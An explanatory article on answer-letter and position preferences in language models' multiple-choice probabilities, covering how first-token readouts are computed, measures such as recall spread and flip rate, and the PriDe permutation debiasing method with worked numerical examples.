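# Answer-letter preferences and permutation debiasing in language models' multiple-choice confidence

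## How a multiple-choice answer becomes a probability

Researchers often test language models with multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark and the same questions can be used for every model. Many models favour certain answer letters or positions in the list regardless of what the options say, which researchers call selection bias. This distorts both test scores and the probabilities that researchers use to measure a model's confidence. Permutation debiasing is a family of methods for correcting the bias. Researchers ask the model the same question several times with the options in different orders, then use the differences between its answers to remove its preference for particular letters. How to make this correction is fairly well understood, but it is much less clear what the corrected probability measures, which depends on how the original probability was obtained.

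### From the prompt to four probabilities

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put thousands of questions to 41 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) and used one plain layout throughout. A question from ARC-Easy, a collection of grade-school science questions, reached the models in several versions, of which this is one:

```
Question: Which type of energy does a radiator give off?
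A. electrical
B. heat
C. light
D. solar
Answer:
```

The *option identifier* is the symbol that labels an option, here A, B, C or D. The *option content* is the option's text, such as "heat", regardless of its position or letter. An *ordering* is one way of assigning the same contents to the letters.

The prompt stops after "Answer:", and the model has to supply what comes next. It works in tokens, the words, word fragments and symbols into which it divides text, and for every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score called a *logit*. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. To turn these scores into probabilities the model applies the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

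p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Most of that vocabulary is irrelevant to the question, so the evaluator keeps only the probabilities of the four letters and rescales them to sum to one. Applying the softmax to the four letter logits alone gives the same result, because the full-vocabulary denominator cancels. These four probabilities, taken from the position where the answer should begin, are the *first-token readout*. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) followed the same rule in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* and traced it to mainstream evaluation frameworks, including the software behind the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

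For the prompt above, Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave A ("electrical") a probability of 0.56 and B ("heat") 0.44, leaving almost nothing for C and D. The model's answer was therefore "electrical".

The difference between two answers' probabilities is often easier to handle as *log-odds*, the logarithm of their ratio. For A against B, the log-odds are ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, which equals the difference between the two logits, z(A) − z(B). (For a single probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)).) Adding a fixed amount to one letter's logit therefore multiplies that letter's odds against each other letter by a fixed factor. In this case, adding 0.25 to B's logit would have changed the answer from A to B, the correct one.

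### What the readout discards

Rescaling always yields probabilities that sum to one, even when the model was about to write something other than a permitted answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice item, including its instruction to reply with a letter, and then asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get the item right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, put almost all its probability on the letter A because it had started to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion, and rescaling turned those tiny probabilities into a complete forecast.

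Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts separated the readers' successes from their failures no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC rose to 0.62 when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, using a phrase that called for a number.

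One precaution is to add up the letters' probabilities before rescaling and check whether the total is small, although a small total does not prove the readout worthless. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues tested a standard confidence score that asks a model whether its own answer is true. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the tokens "True" and "False" together typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet the rescaled comparison of the two still reached an AUC of 0.86. The ratio between two very improbable tokens can therefore carry information, but whether it does has to be checked against the outcomes.

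Most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so an evaluator can read the probability of the wrong token for "A". *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for model evaluation, puts a space before each letter in the list so that the label and the expected answer are the same token. Another problem arises when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because it produces its first token before it has done that reasoning. As *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out, first-token confidence is then not the probability of the answer that the model eventually gives.

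The readout also requires access to the probabilities, which open-weight models provide. Among commercial systems, *MORABLES* (2025) reports that GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for its twenty most likely tokens, which in practice included the answer letters, while Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 returned none. For the three closed models in their study, Ok and colleagues could use only one-letter replies. As a result, most of what researchers know about letter preferences at the level of probabilities comes from open-weight models, many of them small.

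### Why evaluators ask for a letter

An older method, *cloze* scoring, uses no answer letters, and its prompt contains the question but no list of options. The evaluator appends "heat" after "Answer:" and records the probability the model assigns to that text, then does the same with "light", "solar" and "electrical", and takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer. For an option made of several tokens, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Gu and colleagues trace the format to the evaluation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

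Scoring each answer option by the probability of its text was nearly universal by 2022. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued that this measures how likely the text is rather than how likely it is to be the right answer. Asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, a model may give the genuine line a low score because Shakespeare's English is rare. Long options also tend to score lower, since each additional token lowers the summed log-probability.

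Evaluators have tried to correct this by normalising the scores. They divide an option's log-probability by its number of tokens or characters, or they divide its probability by the probability it has without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases. The choice of normalisation can change which option scores highest. Cloze scoring also doesn't let the model compare the options, so "none of the above" becomes close to meaningless. It needs at least one run of the model per option, while the lettered format needs only one run in total.

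Robinson and colleagues tested the alternative, listing the options with letters, on 20 datasets with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. It raised average accuracy over cloze scoring by 8.3 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt, 12.2 with one and 9.7 with as many as would fit. The comparison favoured cloze scoring, because its normalisation was chosen for each dataset after seeing which worked best. In a further test that supports their diagnosis, random capital letters in the options lowered the cloze scores by about 12 points and the lettered scores by about 1.

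GPT-3 showed no such gain. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best cloze variant, whereas Codex scored 83.0% and 65.6%. Robinson and colleagues thought GPT-3 lacked *symbol binding*, the ability to associate each option with its symbol. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes answering by letter as two steps, finding the right phrase and then mapping it to its letter, of which cloze scoring needs only the first.

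For models that can handle both cloze and letter formats, the choice of format makes a large difference to published scores. Gu and colleagues collected scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored nearly the same under cloze scoring, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but with letters they scored 67.6% and 78.6%.

Cloze scoring is still used for models that are small or haven't been trained to follow instructions. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over a hundred languages, uses it for models that have had only their initial training and has the others write out an answer. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared how informative different formats are while a model is still in training. At 2 billion parameters, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and the lettered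 format won 20%. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. They call this shift suggestive because they tested so few models of that size.

With the lettered format, however, the order of the options can affect the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that this cannot happen with a cloze prompt, because the other options never appear in it. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and scored the option texts instead, accuracy usually fell, and they judged this impractical as a remedy.

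### One question, four answers

Four options allow 24 orderings, but using only the four *cyclic orderings* takes fewer model runs. From one to the next, every content moves down one place and the last returns to the top, so each content appears once under each letter. Ok and colleagues put the radiator question to Phi-3-mini in all four. The prompt shown earlier is the second row of this table; the first row is the benchmark's own order, for which they give no probabilities.

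| A | B | C | D | Model's letter | Content chosen | Probability of "heat" | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat | – | – |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The model picks the same letter in every order, so it picks a different answer each time. If the benchmark uses only its own order, it marks the model right, and that result doesn't show that the model answers wrongly in the other three orders. GPT-3 did the same in an example from Robinson and colleagues, choosing A both when A was pizza and when it was French beans.

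Phi-3-mini distinguishes the right answer, "heat", from the wrong ones, but a pull towards A outweighs that distinction each time. "Heat" keeps a substantial share of the probability under B, C and D, while the other options get practically nothing once they leave the top line. "Electrical", for example, gets 0.56 under A in the second row but practically nothing under B and C in the third and fourth, where "heat" and the option labelled A take nearly all the probability. The 0.56 therefore reflects both the option's content and the pull towards A, in proportions that a single prompt cannot reveal. Because A always labels the first line, these four prompts also cannot show whether the model prefers the symbol A or the first place in the list. The strength of the pull varies widely between models.

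Checking the numbers for "heat" against the facts can't settle which one is right. A model's probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often its answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Two weather forecasters can both be calibrated and still give different chances of rain for tomorrow. Likewise, a model could be calibrated under each ordering of the options and still give the same answer to a question a different probability under each.

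A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. On most philosophical accounts, moving the claim that a radiator gives off heat from line B to line D is no reason to change one's credence in it, because the claim itself is the same. Phi-3-mini's readout assigns that claim 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32. Zheng and colleagues assume that a preference for letters can be separated from such numbers, and they describe what is left as the model's "true belief about the option content". Any set of numbers can be reduced to one, for example by averaging, so obtaining a single number doesn't show whether the model had one content-based number that the letters distorted or whether the correction created it.

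## Measuring preferences for letters and positions

Phi-3-mini favored A on the radiator question, but that is only one item. To measure such a preference across a whole benchmark, researchers have to separate it from ordinary mistakes. Accuracy in one answer order can't do this, because a wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. Researchers therefore usually move the correct answers to different positions and check how the score changes.

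### Moving every correct answer to one letter

Zheng and colleagues ran this test on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. They rearranged the options so that the correct content always stood under A, ran the whole benchmark, and then repeated this for B, C and D. A model that chose by content alone would score the same in all four runs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of four of the models:

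| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

With the answer options in their original order, llama-30B, a Meta model from 2023, scores 14 points lower than OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. When every correct answer is placed at A, llama-30B scores higher. Its scores with the correct answers at A and at D differ by 27 points, so on at least 27% of the questions it chose the correct answer in one arrangement and a wrong answer in the other.

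The preferred letter varies from model to model, even within a family trained on the same data. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation that some letters are more often correct in the training text. Each model's preference was moderately similar across subjects and benchmarks.

### Why recall works better than counting letters

A simpler measure is to count how often the model picks each letter. On 1,000 MMLU questions, selected so that each letter was correct 250 times, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The count is informative because the correct answers are evenly spread, which many benchmarks don't guarantee. In the ARC questions used in *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024), A was correct 22.6% of the time and B 26.5%. If C were correct 40% of the time, a model that knew every answer would choose C for 40% of the questions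 and look biased, while a model that chose each letter equally often would look unbiased despite choosing C too rarely.

Zheng and colleagues therefore use *recall*. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with their correct answer under that letter that the model gets right. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of these recalls, which Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) write out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*:

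RStd = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here n is the number of letters, rᵢ is the recall of letter i, and r̄ is the mean of the recalls. If a model answers every question correctly, all recalls are 100% and the spread is zero, however unevenly the correct answers are distributed among the letters.

Recall is closely related to the answer-moving test, because the recall of A is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer was already at A. For llama-30B on MMLU, the recall spread was 8.5 points, and the standard deviation of its four accuracies in the table is 9.7. These two figures can differ if the questions under one letter are harder than those under another, so the recall measure depends on the benchmark placing correct answers at random. Zheng and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options and found no consistent change in the spread.

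The recall spread needs an answer key, and it uses only one ordering, so it doesn't show whether the model would answer a given question differently in another order. Guda and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no key. For each option's content, they compute the variance of its probability across all possible orderings, then average these variances. This detects changes in confidence too small to change the answer. The measure requires 24 runs for a four-option question and doesn't show which letters gained probability.

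### Letter or place in the list

As with the radiator question, none of these measures can separate a preference for a letter (*token bias*) from a preference for a position (*position bias*). *PageRecall* (2026) reports the same problem with a question-answering system that chose D, which was also the last option, for 22 of 50 questions.

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two preferences with two changes to the prompt. In one, they shuffled the letters so that the lines might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Any letter can then stand on any line, and a preference for the first line should spread over all four letters and even out their recalls. In the other, they listed the options without letters and asked the model to give the text of its choice. The results for gpt-3.5-turbo were:

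| Prompt | MMLU recall spread | MMLU accuracy | ARC-Challenge recall spread | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling hardly changed the spread, but removing the letters almost eliminated it. Across all 20 models, removing them lowered the spread by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU and 5.1 on ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias is a primary cause of selection bias and that position bias is weaker and less regular.

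The shuffling result is good evidence of a preference for letters. It does little to rule out a preference for positions, because recall was calculated by letter, and shuffling the letters averages out any effect of position. Shuffled labels also make the prompt unusual, and accuracy fell by three to four points.

Removing the letters sometimes increased the spread. For llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC-Challenge, and for llama-2-70B it rose slightly on both. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, it fell for both models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other, so removing the letters exposed the preference for positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports something similar for models that wrote multiple-choice questions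 themselves. Without letters, they put the correct answer first more often.

Another difficulty is that removing the letters also changes how the evaluator obtains the answer. Zheng and colleagues had to switch the open models to cloze scoring, and gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option in full. Neither procedure requires the model to match an option's content to its letter. If some of the bias arises in that matching, that part would disappear with the letters even if the model had no preference for the symbol A itself. The smaller spread therefore shows that much of the bias depends on answering by letter.

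Other researchers attribute more of the effect to position. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the answer key to search for the best and worst ordering of each question's options. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on CommonsenseQA in the given order, 94.6% with the best orderings and 71.7% with the worst. Scores for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, ranged from 24.6% to 98.7% on a set of three-option logic puzzles. These ranges are far wider than any fixed arrangement would produce, because the researchers chose the ordering separately for each question.

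Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that the order of the options matters when a model's prediction is uncertain between its top candidates and a preference for certain positions decides between them. But they kept the letters in alphabetical order, so moving an option's content changed both its letter and its position. Zheng and colleagues object that this makes the case for position bias less convincing.

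Wei and colleagues varied letter and position separately. They asked each question twice and recorded the *fluctuation rate*, the share of questions on which the model chose a different answer text. To test letters, they kept the answer texts in place and reversed the labels, so that the list read D, C, B, A. To test positions, they reversed the order of the whole list, keeping each answer text with its letter. A third comparison changed both by reversing the answer texts under letters in normal order. WinoGrande, in the table below, is a test in which the model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence.

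| Model and benchmark | Only letters change | Only places change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, ARC-Challenge | 5.7% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| PaLM 2, WinoGrande | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, WinoGrande | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, WinoGrande | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

For the three commercial models, changing the options' positions altered more answers than changing their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons, the exception being PaLM 2 on WinoGrande. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. On WinoGrande, the 7-billion-parameter version behaved as if it always picked the same position regardless of letter, while the 13-billion-parameter version behaved as if it always picked the same letter regardless of position. Both scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so knowledge of the content did little to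 counter either preference.

More recent evidence also suggests that the bias depends more on position than on the option symbols, at least in one setting. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options for 400 legal questions, without the questions themselves, and moved the correct answer through all four positions. When the symbols changed, the models' preference shifted only partly, although it should have shifted fully if it depended on the symbols alone. The paper describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second".

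These experiments don't show that either cause is generally stronger. The balance depends on the model and the task, and the measures also capture different things. Recall spread rises only when a model favours the same letters across many questions. The fluctuation rate counts every changed answer, including changes that favour no letter overall. A model with no position preference can therefore still have a high rate if its leading options are so nearly tied that any disturbance changes its answer.

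### How often answers change and where they land

Ok and colleagues found an exact relation between these two kinds of measure. It holds when the evaluator asks every question in a *balanced* set of orderings, in which each option's content appears equally often under each letter. The cyclic orderings are the smallest such set.

A question *flips* if the model's chosen content changes anywhere in the set, and the *flip rate* FL is the share of questions that flip. If a question with K options doesn't flip, the model chooses the same content as that content moves through the letters, so it picks each letter once. The question contributes an equal share, 1/K, to every letter whether the model's answer is right or wrong, so only questions that flip can make the totals uneven.

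Let f(r) be the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and g(r) the same share among the flipping questions alone. Averaging over both groups of questions gives

f(r) = (1 − FL) · 1/K + FL · g(r)

and subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL · (g(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's deviation from an even share is therefore the deviation among the flipping questions, scaled down by the flip rate. The same must hold for the standard deviation over the letters:

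SD(f) = FL × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the *positional skew*. Neither factor requires an answer key to compute. The objection to counting letters also does not apply, because in a balanced set the correct answer appears under each letter equally often.

A constructed example shows why the product alone is not enough. Two models each answer 100 four-option questions in the four cyclic orderings, giving 400 answers per model. Each cell lists the number of A, B, C and D answers, in that order.

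| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 60 | 20 |
| Answers to questions that don't flip | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Answers to questions that flip | 80, 60, 60, 40 | 40, 20, 20, 0 |
| All answers | 120, 100, 100, 80 | 120, 100, 100, 80 |
| Flip rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Positional skew | 0.059 | 0.177 |
| Product | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The totals are identical, so any measure based on them gives both models the same score. Yet Model X changes its answer on most questions and favours A only slightly, while Model Y is stable on four questions in five and strongly favours A on the rest. Real models differ in the same way. Ok and colleagues report nearly equal unevenness for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, but one changes its answers more often and the other has a stronger preference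 when its answers change.

The spread in recall can be broken down similarly. Across the cyclic orderings, a question that the model always gets right adds equally to the accuracy at every letter, and a question for which it always chooses the same wrong content adds nothing. Differences between letters therefore come only from the questions that flip. To calculate the spread, take the model's accuracy on the flipping questions for each letter that holds the correct answer, then multiply the standard deviation of those accuracies by the flip rate. Unlike the previous calculation, this one needs an answer key.

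Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every question a model flips on produces at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But on four-option benchmarks, the correlation was still −0.88 where accuracy was 75% or lower, a range in which this limit has no effect.

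Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. The gap between those two probabilities in the original order separated flipping from stable questions with an AUC of 0.85. This fits the first half of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, that order matters most when the model is unsure, although Ok and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that uncertainty causes the flips.

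The positional skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.33) and instead followed the model's estimated preference over letters. A correction can therefore change one factor with little effect on the other, as when dividing out a letter preference mainly lowers the skew.

The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, or why it favors some letters or positions. It also doesn't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, and it fails for unbalanced sets of orders. If an evaluator uses only the original order and its reverse, a model that always chooses the same content may put all its answers to a question on A and D, which looks like a preference for the outer letters.

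### Bias in current models

Most of the results so far come from models released between 2022 and early 2025. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with newer models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked for an answer either directly or after written reasoning (*chain of thought*), with zero or five worked examples. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst letter. In the earlier results, this gap was 27.0 points for llama-30B and 13.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

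| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
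| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The table supports this only loosely for direct answers, which are the ones that matter for the first-token readout. The smallest model has the largest gaps, but without examples, Qwen3-235B's gap is almost twice that of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4's is five times that of DeepSeek-V3.2.

Written reasoning helps more consistently. Without worked examples, it narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's slightly. Zheng and colleagues had seen little benefit in 2023, when reasoning lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's recall spread on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5. Telling that model to ignore the options' order did not help either.

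Worked examples can introduce a preference. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, possibly because the correct letters in the examples are unevenly distributed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, llama-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with them.

Bias is often larger outside English, so a low English figure is a poor guide to a model's bias in other languages. Li and colleagues tested four other languages with reasoning and no examples, using 1,425 questions per language, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic, but below 4 in the other three languages. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 in every language.

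Li and colleagues call *thinking models*, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, "almost immune" to the bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was more even across letters with thinking mode on, while DeepSeek-V4's was already nearly even, leaving little room for improvement. A model with similar accuracy across letters can still change its answers when the options are reordered, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

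Ok and colleagues tested whether individual answers change when the options are reordered. They asked three closed OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in each of the four cyclic orderings, requesting a one-letter reply. Such models can answer the same prompt differently, so the researchers also asked every question a second time in its original order. The last two columns each compare two replies to the same question.

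| Model | Flip rate over four orderings | Answer changes when the same prompt is repeated | Answer changes when the options are reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-5.6-terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often after reordering, and repetition alone accounted for most of its changes. A conservative statistical test detected no uneven use of letters in any of the three models. However, one-letter replies are a coarse measure, because a mild preference could shift the underlying probabilities without changing many answers.

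The comparison also affects how to read older results from commercial systems. Wei and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token each time, and relied on this to make the replies reproducible. If the systems' replies to the same prompt still varied, some of the fluctuation that Wei and colleagues attributed to letters and positions was ordinary inconsistency. Measuring how much would require repeating the unchanged prompt.

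## Splitting the observed probability into a letter prior and a content term

Counting a model's answers can show that it prefers some letters, but correcting its probabilities requires estimating how much that preference contributed to each one. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method for this called *PriDe* (debiasing with prior estimation). It assumes that the letter preference and the content combine in one particular way. If they do, asking a question with its options in a few different orders is enough to separate the two exactly, without an answer key.

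### The factorization

PriDe treats the probability of a letter as the product of two numbers, one for the letter and one for the content next to it. The *letter prior*, π(i), is the model's preference for letter i. The *content term*, c(k), is the weight the model gives to content k. Each set of numbers sums to one. If I(i) is the content under letter i in ordering I, the observed probability of letter i is

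p(i | I) = π(i) · c(I(i)) / Z(I)

where Z(I) is the sum of the products over all the letters and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This equation is the *factorization*.

We can picture the factorization as drawing a letter at random from π and, independently, a content from c. If both belong to the same line of the prompt, that line is the answer. Otherwise, we draw both again. The probability of ending on a given line is then proportional to π times c, and Z(I) is the probability that one pair of draws matches. This sampling procedure only illustrates the arithmetic, and a model need not compute its answer this way. Zheng and colleagues similarly interpret the factorization as independence between the model's beliefs about letters and about contents.

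Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With content x under A and content y under B, the log-odds of A against B are

ln(p(A | I) / p(B | I)) = ln(π(A) / π(B)) + ln(c(x) / c(y))

The letter preference therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of A against B, whatever the two lines contain.

This form assumes that the content term does not change with the ordering, so "heat" has the same weight on line B as on line D. It also assumes that the letter prior may vary from question to question but not with the arrangement of a question's options, so the pull towards A is equally strong whether A labels "heat" or "electrical".

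Zheng and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable and adopt them to make the derivation tractable. The assumptions clearly fail for some questions. An option that reads "both A and B" changes its meaning when the other options move, and "all of the above" makes little sense as the first option. The assumptions can also fail on ordinary questions if a model scores each option partly by comparison with the one before it, because an option's weight then depends on its neighbour.

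The letter prior covers both token bias and position bias. PriDe removes them together, so it works the same way whichever is stronger.

### Deriving the prior from reordered prompts

A single prompt isn't enough to separate the two factors. With four options, it gives three independent numbers, because the four probabilities sum to one, but the letter prior and the content term have three unknowns each. The four cyclic orderings together give twelve independent numbers for the same six unknowns.

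The derivation starts by taking the logarithm of the factorization:

ln p(i | I) = ln π(i) + ln c(I(i)) − ln Z(I)

Next, add up this equation for one letter over all n cyclic orderings. The letter prior is the same each time, so it contributes n · ln π(i). Each content appears under the letter exactly once, so the content terms contribute ln c(1) + ln c(2) + … + ln c(n), which is the same total for every letter. The sum of the ln Z(I) terms doesn't depend on the letter either. Combining everything that is the same for all letters into one constant K gives

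Σ ln p(i | I) = n · ln π(i) + K

Dividing by n and taking the exponential turns the left side into the *geometric mean* of the letter's probabilities, which is the nth root of their product. Call it g(i). The right side becomes π(i) times a constant, which disappears when the geometric means are rescaled to sum to one:

π(i) = g(i) / (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n))

The same derivation works for all 24 orderings of four options, because each content appears under each letter six times. It doesn't work for an unbalanced set, such as the original order and its reverse, because the totals for different letters would then include different contents.

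A constructed example with three options shows the method at work. Suppose the letter prior is 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the content term is 0.35 for x, 0.45 for y and 0.20 for z. The model favours y on content but has a strong preference for A. The factorization then gives these probabilities:

| Contents under A, B, C | Prior × content | Sum of products | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Content chosen |
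|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.175, 0.135, 0.040 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.114 | x |
| z, x, y | 0.100, 0.105, 0.090 | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.356 | 0.305 | x |
| y, z, x | 0.225, 0.060, 0.070 | 0.355 | 0.634 | 0.169 | 0.197 | y |

The model picks x in the default order, although its content term favours y. It picks x again in the next order, so a majority vote over the three answers would also return x.

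The geometric mean of the three probabilities of A is the cube root of 0.500 × 0.339 × 0.634, or 0.475. The geometric means for B and C are 0.285 and 0.190. Dividing each by their sum, 0.951, gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, exactly the prior used to construct the example.

Dividing the default row by this prior gives 1.000 for x, 1.286 for y and 0.571 for z, which rescale to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The other two rows give the same result, so y now has the highest probability in every ordering.

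An ordinary average of each letter's probabilities gives 0.491, 0.304 and 0.206, which is close to the prior but not exact, because the sum of products differs between the rows. Only the geometric mean turns those differences into a common factor that cancels.

One weakness of the geometric mean is that it is very sensitive to small probabilities. If a letter's probability in one of four orderings falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, its geometric mean falls by a factor of almost 1.8, even though both numbers are practically zero. This matters for confident models, which give most letters very little probability on most questions.

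The formula also returns a prior for any set of positive probabilities, including sets that no combination of letter prior and content term could produce. A plausible prior is therefore not evidence that the factorization holds.

### Applying the prior to a whole benchmark

Estimating a separate prior for every question would require asking every question in all the cyclic orderings. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small sample and apply it to the rest of the benchmark:

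1. Choose a random share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each of them in all n cyclic orderings.
2. Compute a prior for each sampled question from the geometric means. For the answer to that question, average the probabilities that each content received over the orderings.
3. Average the priors of the sampled questions to obtain a *global prior*.
4. Ask each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by the global prior, rescale, and take the option with the highest result.

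If a is the sampled share and n is the number of options, PriDe needs an average of 1 + a(n − 1) model runs per question. With a 5% sample, this is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs for four options and 1.2 for five. On a benchmark of 10,000 four-option questions, PriDe would need 11,500 runs, whereas asking every question in all four cyclic orderings would need 40,000.

The derivation lets each question have its own letter prior, but step 4 adds an assumption by using one global prior for every remaining question. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated prior hardly changed as they increased the sample from 2% to 20% of the questions, and they concluded that the preference is similar across questions. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since an average can be stable even when the individual priors vary widely.

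In the constructed example, a mismatch between the question's own prior and the benchmark average can leave an error in place. Suppose the question's prior is still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the benchmark average is 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Dividing the default row by the average and rescaling gives 0.44 for x, 0.39 for y and 0.16 for z. The correction moves the probabilities in the right direction, but the model still answers x.

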